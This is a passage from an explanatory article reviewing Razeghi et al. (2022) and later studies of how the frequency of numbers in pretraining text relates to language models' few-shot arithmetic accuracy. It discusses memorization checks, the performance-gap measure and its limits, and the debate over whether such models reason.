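# Razeghi et al. (2022) on pretraining term frequency and few-shot arithmetic in language models

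## The question before 2022 and how the study tested it

Large language models learn most of what they can do, including arithmetic, from the text they are trained on. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model's accuracy at arithmetic depends on how common the numbers are in that text. They begin with two multiplications by GPT-J, an open model from 2021. GPT-J correctly gives 432 for 24 × 18, but it gives 462 for 23 × 18, when the answer is 414. A person with pencil and paper would find the two about equally hard. But 24 is more common than 23 in GPT-J's training text, and over many products GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate with 24.

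One pair of products proves very little, and 23 is not an obscure number, since it occurs in the training text on the order of ten million times. The example matters because it was already unclear, before the study, what a right answer from a language model is evidence of.

Developers pretrain a language model such as GPT-J on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. They adjust the model's parameters (GPT-J has six billion) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They don't program in the rules of multiplication, so any ability GPT-J has to compute 23 × 18 comes from predicting text in which some arithmetic problems, and some numbers, appear more often than others.

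A model trained in this way could produce 414 by memorization, because the corpus contained "23 × 18 = 414" or something very close to it. Or it could do so by generalization, using a learned procedure that also works on products the corpus did not contain. Correct answers to two-digit problems are not enough to distinguish the two, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of their products is small relative to six billion parameters. The model could also do something in between, such as use a procedure that works well on familiar numbers and badly on others.

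### GPT-3's arithmetic and the check for memorized answers

The claim that language models had learned to calculate rather than just repeat answers goes back to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without further training for particular tasks. They used few-shot prompting, which means putting k solved examples, or "shots", in the prompt before the question. With k = 0, the model sees only the question.

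Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random instances of each. On two-digit addition it scored 76.9% with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with up to fifty. In the few-shot setting, it scored 80.2% on three-digit addition and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition right only about half the time, so the skill seemed to depend on model size.

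They also checked for memorization by searching GPT-3's training text for each of their three-digit problems in two written forms, "NUM1 + NUM2 =" and "NUM1 plus NUM2". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorized only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers from a stored table.

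This is decent evidence against a stored table of three-digit sums, but weaker evidence about arithmetic in general. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so a low rate of matches is expected. Brown and colleagues report no such search for two-digit problems, where GPT-3 scored best and a full table is small. A search for exact phrases also misses sums laid out in columns and sums in reverse order, such as 45 + 98 when the test problem is 98 + 45.

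Brown and colleagues ran a second, broader check on their benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models. They flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training text (usually 13 words, fewer for short items), scored GPT-3 on the remaining items, and found that most results changed little. The table of overlap results lists no arithmetic task, so the case against memorization in arithmetic rested on the phrase search and the carrying errors.

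Razeghi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both checks. Matching whole phrases can reveal only whether a particular problem was in the corpus. Suppose a model never saw 23 × 18 but multiplies 24 more reliably than 23 because 24 appeared more often in its training data. No phrase search would detect this difference, which would be a reason to doubt that the model has a general method of multiplying. Detecting it requires counting how often each number appears in the corpus, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's corpus.

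### A public corpus and three open models

EleutherAI, a group of researchers formed in 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, filled this gap by releasing a corpus called the Pile. It contains 825 GiB of English text, usually described as 800 GB, from 22 sources that include web pages, books, patents, court opinions, computer code and scientific papers (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). Anyone could download it, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J were among the models trained on it (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022, *Datasheet for the Pile*).

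One of the Pile's 22 sources, DeepMind Mathematics, is a collection of problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and other topics, written as questions in ordinary language. Gao and colleagues thought language models might be bad at mathematics partly because their training text contained too few mathematical problems, so they added this collection. It takes up 7.75 GiB, and one full pass over the Pile includes it twice. GPT-J was therefore certainly trained on exercises of this general kind, and memorization was a real possibility.

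Razeghi and colleagues tested three EleutherAI models, GPT-J-6B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, whose names give their parameter counts in billions. All three were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with term counts from its training text, and could compare models of different sizes trained on the same data.

Kassner and colleagues in 2020 and Wei and colleagues in 2021 had already studied frequency in controlled experiments that varied the pretraining text. According to Razeghi and colleagues, both groups found that frequency helps determine whether a model memorizes a given fact or the grammatical rule for a given verb form. The 2022 study was new in looking for the effect in arithmetic, in already trained models, with counts from a corpus of this size.

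### Counting, prompting and scoring

Razeghi, Logan and two colleagues posted a preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, in February 2022 and published a revised version that December, with "Numerical" added to the title. The procedure is mostly the same in both.

They began by counting. Using a cloud service that spreads a computation over many machines, they counted how often every whole number of fewer than seven digits occurs in the Pile. They also counted how often certain terms occur close together, within a window of five words. They write ω for such a count, with the terms in braces after it. For the problem 23 × 18 = 414 three counts matter:

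- ω{23} is the number of times that 23 occurs anywhere in the Pile.
- ω{23, 18} is the number of times that the two operands, 23 and 18, occur within the same window. Order makes no difference, so ω{18, 23} is the same count.
- ω{23, 414} is the number of times that an operand and the correct answer occur within the same window.

These counts are not limited to multiplication problems. "Pages 18 to 23" adds one to ω{23, 18} just as "23 × 18" does, and most of the occurrences counted in ω{23} are presumably dates, prices, page numbers and the like. This makes the test interesting, because there is no obvious reason why someone who knows how to multiply should do it better with numbers that are common in dates.

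Razeghi and colleagues then chose operands of one or two digits from the 200 most frequent numbers in the corpus, because they wanted numbers that the models would probably represent reliably. "Rare" is therefore relative in this study, since even the rarest operands occur millions of times.

They then put each problem into a fixed template, "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:", in the same style as Brown and colleagues' prompts, and had the model continue the text. Before the question they placed 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples of the same task. Because the choice of examples can affect the score, they drew the examples at random five times and averaged the results. They specify in the preprint that they took the examples from the task's own set of problems and tested the model on the rest.

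There were eleven tasks in all.

| Task | Sample question | Cases in the preprint | Cases in the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | What is 23 plus 18? | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Multiplication | What is 23 times 18? | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition, operation hidden | What is 23 # 18? (answer: 41) | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Multiplication, operation hidden | What is 23 # 18? (answer: 414) | 5,000 | 10,000 |
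| Minutes to seconds | What is 24 minutes in seconds? | 79 | 79 |
| Hours to minutes, days to hours, weeks to days, months to weeks, years to months, decades to years | What is 24 hours in minutes? | 100 each | 100 each |

In the tasks with a hidden operation, the symbol "#" replaces "plus" or "times", and the model has to infer which one it means from the solved examples. Without examples, the question has no single correct answer, so these tasks have no zero-shot score. Razeghi and colleagues took the idea from an earlier evaluation of another large model, Megatron-Turing.

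The time conversion tasks test multiplication without stating the operation or the multiplier. Converting hours to minutes always means multiplying by 60, and Razeghi and colleagues expected this to be easier than multiplying two arbitrary two-digit numbers because the second operand never changes. The counts include the unit of time. For converting 24 hours to minutes, they are ω{24, hours}, ω{24, hours, 60}, which adds the unstated multiplier, and ω{24, hours, 1440}, which adds the answer instead.

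### The performance gap

To compress all this into one figure, Razeghi and colleagues defined the performance gap, Δ. It takes a few steps. Pick the kind of count, say ω for one operand. For each operand, work out the model's accuracy over all the problems in which that operand appears. This gives a list of pairs, each with a frequency and an accuracy, which they call Ω. Put the list in order of frequency, and then

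Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω>90%) − Acc(Ω<10%)

where Ω>90% is the most frequent tenth of the list, Ω<10% is the least frequent tenth, and Acc is the average accuracy within each. A subscript shows which count supplied the order: Δ1 for one operand, Δ1,2 for two operands, Δ1,y for an operand and the answer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher tests twenty operands, so a tenth of the list is two operands. The two most common are 10 and 20, and the model gets 70% of the problems containing 10 right and 62% of those containing 20. The two rarest are 83 and 97, with accuracies of 15% and 9%. The averages are 66% and 12%, so Δ1 is 66 − 12 = 54 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the other sixteen operands.

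The study uses a hundred possible operands, so the most and least frequent tenths contain ten each, and each operand's accuracy is an average over many products. There are only 79 time conversions, however, so each tenth contains about eight questions, and a single question accounts for about an eighth of its group's average. Razeghi and colleagues chose a tenth because it makes the measure simple and intuitive, and they also plot accuracy over the whole range of frequencies.

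Interpreting Δ requires knowing the average accuracy, because the gap is limited when a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. If a model answers 2% of problems correctly overall, Δ is at most about 20 points, even if all the correct answers fall in the most frequent tenth. The same limit applies at 98%, even if all the errors fall in the least frequent tenth.

If a model has learned to multiply, it should do about as well on 24 × X as on 23 × X over the same values of X, so Δ should be close to zero. A large positive Δ means that the model's success is concentrated on common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that a Δ of zero may be necessary before anyone credits a model with reasoning, but they doubt that it would be enough, partly because there is no settled definition of "reasoning".

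### Changes between the preprint and the published version

In the preprint, the first operand was a number below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which makes 5,000 cases. Razeghi and colleagues averaged accuracy by the first operand only, so the figure for 23 came from 23 × 1 up to 23 × 50. In the published version, both operands run from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 cases, and the figure for 23 covers every problem in which either operand is 23. This is the better design, since the question of frequency applies equally to both operands. It also makes the multiplications harder overall, because it adds second operands from 51 to 99. GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication with two examples is 35.9% in the preprint and 25.5% in the published version.

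Razeghi and colleagues also changed their method of counting. For the preprint, they used a tokenizer (a program that cuts text into units) that cuts only at white space. On its own, this rule leaves punctuation attached, so "24," and "24" are different units. For the published version, they used a slightly modified form of the English tokenizer from spaCy, an open-source software library, which separates punctuation from words and numbers. The two versions therefore differ in both the problems and the counts used to rank the operands, so a value of Δ from one is not directly comparable with a value from the other.

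## What the 2022 study found and what it could not rule out

In the published version of the study, GPT-J got 25.5% of multiplications right with two solved examples in the prompt, and it did far better on common numbers than on rare ones. Razeghi and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the most frequent tenth of problems and the least frequent tenth. The gap was 69.2 percentage points when they ranked problems by the frequency of one operand, 83.9 when they ranked by both operands together, and 87.0 when they ranked by an operand and the answer. This last gap means that the model got at least 87% of the most frequent tenth right and at most 13% of the least frequent tenth. GPT-J was much better at addition, with an accuracy of 80.6% and corresponding gaps of 29.2, 32.1 and 44.5 points.

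The table gives some of the published results for the four arithmetic tasks, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap, one operand | Gap, both operands | Gap, operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
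| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Multiplication, operation hidden | 2 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiplication, operation hidden | 16 | 5.2 | 21.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Addition, operation hidden | 2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Addition, operation hidden | 16 | 15.1 | 17.2 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

Without examples, GPT-J got almost nothing right, even in addition. It is unlikely to have learned to add from two examples, so the examples probably showed it what kind of answer to give. When "#" replaced the name of the operation, accuracy stayed low no matter how many examples the prompt contained. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-J could not work out the operation from the examples, and may have been matching patterns from its training text when the numbers were common in that text.

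The abstracts of both versions report a gap of more than 70 points "in some cases". In the preprint, some gaps based on counts of a single operand were this large. For multiplication with two examples, Razeghi and colleagues reported 35.9% accuracy and a one-operand gap of 77.6 points, and the gap stayed above 70 with more examples. In the published arithmetic table, the largest one-operand gap is 69.2 points, so only the gaps based on counts of two numbers together support the abstract's claim. The one-operand gap falls short by less than a point, but the kind of count matters because a text in which 23 occurs near 414 may well contain the product 23 × 18.

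### Time conversions and the number of examples

The gaps below for time conversions come from ranking questions by how often the number and its unit occur together, as in "24 hours".

| Conversion | Accuracy, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 87.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
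| Days to hours | 12.1 | 43.3 | 26.0 | 67.7 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 28.0 | 44.0 | 30.9 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 84.5 | 9.0 | 54.0 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 56.7 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 |

When GPT-J converted minutes to seconds with 16 examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 87.5 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth. It therefore got at most 12.5% right in the least frequent tenth. It had learned from the examples to convert common numbers of minutes but not rare ones, although the multiplier is always 60.

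By contrast, when converting decades to years with 16 examples, GPT-J got every question right, so there was no accuracy gap between frequent and rare terms. Razeghi and colleagues think the model probably generalized, since the task only requires putting a zero at the end of the number. They also say they may have missed a frequency effect by counting the wrong terms. That cannot explain the result at 100% accuracy, because counting other terms would still show no difference in accuracy.

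Razeghi and colleagues also report that, with some exceptions, the gap grows as the prompt includes more examples. They take this as a further sign that GPT-J relies on patterns in its training text. Between 2 and 16 examples, the gap grows clearly in four of the seven time conversions and in both hidden-operation tasks. But in plain addition over the same range, the one-operand gap falls from 29.2 to 17.9 points, and the gap for an operand and the answer halves. In multiplication, all the growth comes between zero and two examples. The preprint included the same claim, and its addition results fit the claim better. There, the gap for both operands rose from 21.7 to 27.3 points, and the gap for an operand and the answer rose from 21.9 to 31.0.

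The choice of few-shot examples may matter as well as their number. *Study of Pretraining Bias and Frequencies* (2023), from Virginia Tech, reports that examples containing common numbers can improve a model's performance. Razeghi and colleagues chose their examples at random, so their results average over any effect of this choice.

### The check for memorized answers

For the published version, Razeghi and colleagues checked whether all these gaps could be explained by GPT-J having memorized the products of common numbers. They plotted its accuracy with two examples against ω{23, 18, 414}, the number of times that both operands and the answer occur close together. Accuracy rose with this count, as they expected from earlier work on memorization. They then treated every triple of numbers with an average accuracy above 85% as memorized, removed it, and plotted accuracy on the remaining problems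 against the frequency of one operand and of both. Accuracy still depended strongly on frequency, so they concluded that memorization alone could not explain the effect.

This check is weaker than it sounds because it selects problems by accuracy, not by whether the corpus contained them. If GPT-J had a reliable method of multiplying by 10, the filter would remove 37 × 10 as memorized. It would also keep a memorized product that GPT-J recalled with only three of the five sets of examples. The remaining problems are those GPT-J answered unreliably, for whatever reason. Still, removing the problems it answered most accurately should weaken the link between frequency and accuracy, since many of them involve common numbers. The link survived, which is some evidence that perfectly memorized products did not account for all of it.

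In their introduction, Razeghi and colleagues describe a different filter, which removes frequent combinations of numbers. That would have been a better test, and they already had the counts for it. But a high count does not prove that the corpus contained the product. A search for the written equation, like the one Brown and colleagues ran for GPT-3, would be stronger evidence.

Razeghi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorization as the difference between a model's accuracy on an example when that example is in the training data and when it is not. A conclusive test would need to measure this difference directly, which means training a model both ways. Other researchers applied the definition to language models and found that memorized examples strongly influence predictions on similar cases. Razeghi and colleagues accept that this could explain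 their own results. GPT-J might then get 24 × 19 right partly because it had memorized 24 × 18, and no filter on individual problems would remove the effect.

### Common numbers are easier to multiply

Besides memorization, the difficulty of the problems could also explain why models do better with common numbers. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any ordinary method. To get 20 × 18, one can double 18 and add a zero, which gives 360. To get 23 × 18, one can do the same and then add 3 × 18 = 54, with a carry, to get 414. Someone who knew the method but sometimes made mistakes would therefore do better with 20 than with 23, even after practising equally with both.

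Common numbers tend to be small or round, and studies of how people use numbers suggest that this matters a great deal for the 2022 results. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in British texts and speech and found that small numbers are more common than large ones, and that round numbers are more common than others of similar size. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, studied the numbers from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly with the square of the number, so a number three times as large was about one ninth as common. Numbers divisible by 10, 5, 3 or 2 were more common than their size alone would predict.

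If the Pile follows this pattern, most of the ten most frequent operands have a single digit, and the ten least frequent are numbers like 79 and 87. The one-operand gap is then the difference in accuracy between problems like 7 × 18 and problems like 87 × 18. In the usual written method, 7 × 18 takes two one-digit multiplications, while 87 × 18 takes four and more carrying. Some of the 69.2 points must come from this difference in difficulty, but the published results are not enough to determine how many.

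The difference in size between 23 and 24 is too small to explain why GPT-J was over 20 points better with 24, but other properties of the numbers might explain it. Every multiple of 24 is even, so the last digit of the answer has five possible values instead of ten. 24 also has many small factors, so a model could calculate 24 × 18 through other products, such as 12 × 36. Pajot and colleagues found that 24 is also more common than 26 in all six languages, and they attribute such differences to the simpler factors of 24. So the properties that might make a number easier to multiply also seem to make people use it more. This objection applies less to addition, because 24 + 18 and 23 + 18 take the same steps. But adding 20 never requires a carry from the last digit, and adding a large number is more likely to take the sum past 100.

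People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. They are slower and make more mistakes on 9 × 8 than on 2 × 3. One explanation is that schoolchildren practise the larger problems less, but the cause is still in dispute, according to *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*. *Arithmetic on Your Phone* confirmed the effect in a large sample of people doing sums on mobile devices. So a gap between common and rare numbers does not by itself show that someone cannot multiply, and even in people it is hard to separate practice from difficulty.

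Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder (a factor that affects both frequency and accuracy). They recommend experiments that change the training data. This is a fair response, although elsewhere they write of a "strong effect" of frequency, which implies causation.

Later work on other tests has had the same problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school word problems. To measure how difficult a question's numbers are, it adds up their base-10 logarithms, so 23 and 18 together score about 2.6. The paper suggests that a high score might lead to errors because models split longer numbers into more pieces and because larger numbers are probably rarer in training data. A single score like this cannot separate the effect of rarity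 from the effect of size.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) comes closest to separating the effects of a number's frequency and its size, though for counting rather than multiplication. It reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to count the words or characters in lists of 1 to 100 items. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the correct number's frequency than with its size (0.84 versus 0.70 for GPT-4 counting words). The researchers also picked numbers at least twice as common as their near neighbours and compared each with the numbers one and two places above and below it. This kept the average size the same, and the models were still much more accurate when the answer was a common number.

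A list of 50 words is no easier to count than a list of 49, so difficulty cannot explain this result. But the common number here is the answer, not an operand. A model that only estimates the length of a list, and tends to output common numbers when its estimate is uncertain, will be right more often when the true count is a common number. A similar tendency may have affected GPT-J's multiplication results, since round operands give round products. The gap in multiplication was largest when the ranking included the answer, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

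### Recognizing a number and multiplying it

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers learned during training. If GPT-J had a poor representation of 23, it might fail at 23 × 18 even with a sound method of multiplying, much as a person might if a digit were badly printed. Alex Tamkin, a machine learning researcher, raised this possibility in February 2022, the month the preprint appeared.

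In the published version, Razeghi and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that recognizing numbers is part of numerical reasoning, so a model that cannot recognize them lacks the skill. They also doubt that recognition was the problem, because even the rarest operands occur millions of times in the Pile.

The argument about what counts as numerical reasoning does not settle much, because a model that has a general method but represents some numbers poorly is different from a model with no general method, even if both get 23 × 18 wrong. The argument from frequency is better, but the study's addition results are stronger evidence. With 16 examples, GPT-J got 83.9% of additions right, with a one-operand gap of 17.9 points. Assuming it did at least as well on the most frequent tenth as on average, it got at least 66% right on the least frequent tenth, which it could hardly have done without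 recognizing the numbers. In multiplication with two examples, the gap was 69.2 points, so it got at most 30.8% right on the least frequent tenth of the same operands.

So GPT-J could identify the rare numbers well enough to add them. Multiplication may still require better representations than addition does, and representations seem to vary with frequency. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent factual relations in a simpler form when the terms are common in the training text. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted whole numbers up to 10,000 in four corpora and examined nine models trained on them in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*. Where large numbers were less rare, the models spaced them further apart internally, and models with wider spacing were better at judging which of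 two numbers is larger. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that a number can occur millions of times and still have a worse representation than a more common one.

### Why a small gap can mislead

A short calculation gives the exact limit on Δ at very low or very high accuracy. Let A be the average accuracy over all the terms, counting each term equally. The most frequent tenth makes up a tenth of this average, so

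A ≥ 0.1 × Acc(Ω>90%), and therefore Acc(Ω>90%) ≤ 10A.

Accuracy on the least frequent tenth cannot be below zero, so Δ ≤ 10A. Similarly, if E = 1 − A is the error rate, the least frequent tenth can have an error rate of at most 10E, and accuracy on the most frequent tenth cannot exceed 100%, so Δ ≤ 10E. These limits matter only when accuracy is below 10% or above 90%, because otherwise both are at least 100 points.

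Several performance gaps in the study are close to the largest possible at the model's accuracy. Without examples, GPT-J scored 1.0% on four of the time conversions, with a gap of 10.0 points when the frequency ranking included the answer. Each of these tasks has 100 questions, so the model got one right, and that question was among the ten most frequent. This is the largest gap one correct answer can produce, but it depends entirely on that answer.

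When GPT-J multiplied without examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 2.6%, so the accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths of terms could not exceed 26 points. When frequency was measured by how often an operand and the answer appeared together, the gap was 21.4 points, or 82% of that maximum. With two examples, the gap was 87.0 points out of a possible 100. The second gap is four times as large, but GPT-J's correct answers were concentrated among common numbers to about the same degree in both cases.

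This limit affects the comparison between models. Razeghi and colleagues tested the two smaller GPT-Neo models on arithmetic with two and eight examples. They reported that these models were less accurate and succeeded mainly on common numbers, but that the effect of the training text was much weaker than in the larger model. A model with 3% accuracy cannot have a gap above 30 points, so a smaller gap does not show that it depends less on common numbers. The same limit applies to a model much better than GPT-J, with 97% accuracy, whatever method it uses. Δ may therefore fall only because a model makes fewer mistakes.

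### A gap of zero as a test of reasoning

Razeghi and colleagues recommend that nobody claim a model can reason without first showing that its accuracy does not depend on term frequencies in its training text. In their view, equal accuracy on frequent and rare terms may be necessary for such a claim but is probably not sufficient, and the models of the time did not achieve it. To make such checks easier, Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues (2022) presented *Snoopy*, an online tool that plots the accuracy of EleutherAI's models on more than 20 benchmarks against term counts from the Pile.

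Razeghi et al. are right that a small gap in accuracy between frequent and rare terms is not sufficient to show reasoning. A lookup table of all 10,000 products would have perfect accuracy and a gap of zero without any reasoning. A model can also have a gap of zero because it gets almost every question wrong. Without examples, GPT-J's gap for a number and its unit was zero in six of the seven time conversions, where it got about 1% of the questions right.

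It is less clear whether a zero gap is necessary, since someone who knows the correct method but sometimes makes mistakes will also have a positive gap. Requiring a zero gap is fair only if the model makes no mistakes or the common and rare numbers are equally hard to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues did not match their numbers for difficulty.

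## 2023: the effect during training, and its use in the debate over reasoning

The 2022 study tested finished models, so it could not show when in training the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers appears. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the multiplication test on a family of sixteen models, also called Pythia, whose whole training history is public. EleutherAI trained the models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained once on the full Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. All the models trained on the same copy saw the same text in the same order, and the team saved 154 checkpoints of each (copies of the model from particular points in training), so researchers can work out exactly which text a checkpoint had seen.

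Biderman and colleagues used the models trained on the copy without near-duplicates and took their problems from the 2022 preprint. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each first operand occurred in the text it had been trained on so far, then calculated the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths of these operands. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for prompts with four solved examples.

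| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

At the end of training, the largest model had a gap of 75.6 points, close to the 77.6 points that Razeghi and colleagues reported in the preprint for GPT-J with two examples in the prompt. The original result therefore holds for a second family of models, although both families were trained on versions of the same corpus.

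Biderman and colleagues describe the link between frequency and accuracy as an emergent property, meaning one that appears only in larger models. In their introduction, they say it arises in a "phase change" after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The multiplication gaps do not fit this timing well. The gap in the 2.8-billion-parameter model had already reached 33.6 points by step 39,000, and the gap in the 12-billion-parameter model grew by 11 to 18 points between consecutive checkpoints in the table until step 117,000.

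A more basic problem with the claim about size is that a model that gets few products right must have a small gap, because the gap cannot exceed ten times the model's average accuracy. Biderman and colleagues say that the smaller models rarely answered correctly, but they give no overall accuracies alongside the multiplication gaps. The 1-billion-parameter model's gap of 12.8 points may therefore mean that most of its few correct answers involved common numbers. The ability to multiply may emerge with size, rather than the dependence on common numbers.

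This limit cannot account for the large gaps. By the end of training, the 12-billion model got at least 75.6% right on the most frequent tenth of first operands and at most 24.4% on the least frequent tenth. Even improvement across all numbers would not have opened a gap, so the model learned to multiply some numbers before others. It is unclear whether it learned these first because they were common or because they were easier. Biderman and colleagues point out that Pythia removes differences in architecture, training data and settings between models. But their design does not separate frequency from difficulty, because small and round numbers are presumably the common ones at every checkpoint.

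They ran a similar test on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, following earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues. For each question, they counted the training passages that contained all the important names from both the question and the answer. Here too, the link between frequency and accuracy depended on model size, and mainly the larger models improved as training went on. Such a link is unsurprising for trivia, because a model cannot calculate a historical fact and has to have read it somewhere, whereas it could have learned a method for arithmetic.

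### What kind of text teaches arithmetic

Later in 2023, two members of the original team and two new collaborators tested the effect of changing a model's training data in *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data* (Razeghi, Ivison et al.). They took the finished Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it for 2,000 more steps, about 1.4% of the length of its original training, on one chosen part of the Pile at a time. Because the model had already been trained on the Pile, the extra training mostly changed how much weight the chosen text had. For comparison, they also trained the model on a random sample of the Pile.

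They then tested each version on 200 random problems of each arithmetic type, with eight examples in the prompt. They also tested it on 2,305 primary-school word problems from the ASDiv collection, with examples that wrote out the steps before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Further training on | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Word problems |
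|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
| Random sample of the Pile | 62.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 89.0 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Code with comments | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Code without comments | 43.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| Documents with numbers and words like "thus" | 54.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 13.1 |

DeepMind Mathematics, the Pile's collection of questions and answers, greatly improved addition, but the model solved no word problems. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that a model also needs robust language skills to connect the steps of a solution. Code made two-digit addition worse but slightly improved performance on word problems, by about three points over the random sample when the code included comments.

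So the kind of text matters, as well as how often a number appears in it. The documents with numbers and explanatory words, which included medical papers and legal proceedings, did not help with addition. The 2022 study counted a number in a court record the same as a number in a written sum. If models learn mostly from exercises, those counts may predict accuracy partly because numbers that are common overall also appear in more exercises.

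The experiment did not settle this, because the researchers did not measure the gap between common and rare numbers before and after the extra training. The extra training did little for multiplication, where the 2022 gaps were largest. Accuracy rose from 1% to 4%, or from 2 correct answers to 8.

The 66-point gap in the Pythia results means that the 2.8-billion-parameter model got at least 66% right on the most frequent tenth of first operands, yet a model of the same size got only 2 of 200 random two-digit products (1%) right. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and ranges of numbers, but the figures are hard to reconcile unless the most frequent operands in the Pythia test were mostly single digits. If they were, much of the gap could come from one-digit operands being easier than two-digit ones.

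The team also removed any test problems it found in the chosen training text. DeepMind Mathematics contained 247 of them. If these were all arithmetic problems, the collection contained about two in five of the test's 600 sums and products. The model had probably seen many of these during its original training, so memorized answers may have contributed to its baseline scores. Memorization is less likely to explain the gains, since the extra training left these problems out.

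### Mitchell's argument from the 2022 result

By 2023 the frequency result had become evidence in a wider debate over whether language models reason. In her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that reasoning usually requires abstraction, so someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not only 23 + 37. She takes the finding by Razeghi and colleagues as a sign that the tested models lack a general ability to do arithmetic and rely instead on "a kind of 'memorization'", which she explains as matching patterns in their training text. She argues that if models mostly work like this, people cannot trust them on problems unlike those in that text.

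Mitchell also cites an informal test by Horace He, then an undergraduate researcher at Cornell. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of ten published afterwards. This looks like memorization in the ordinary sense, because GPT-4 had probably seen the older problems with their solutions. The multiplication result is different, because the effect of frequency remained after the products that GPT-J had presumably memorized were removed.

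Mitchell explains that she uses the word to mean something broader than stored answers, so the published finding does not contradict her. But the broader meaning makes her claim harder to test, because a model that guesses from similar memorized products would do better with common numbers, and so would a model that has learned a real method but was trained more on those numbers.

Mitchell's conclusion also fits multiplication better than addition. GPT-J got most additions right, which is hard to explain if it had no general ability to add. But she writes that the question of memorization versus reasoning is "not all-or-nothing".

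### Unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks

Two research groups tested the idea more directly in 2023 by making a task less familiar while changing the required procedure as little as possible. Their results concern GPT-4 and other models of that period, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared eleven ordinary tasks with counterfactual versions, in which one of the usual rules is different. For arithmetic, they changed the number base. Addition in base 9 follows the method taught in school, except that one carries at nine instead of ten, because the only digits are 0 to 8. To add 25 and 46, one first adds 5 and 6, which makes eleven, or one nine and two left over. One writes 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 72 instead of the usual 71.

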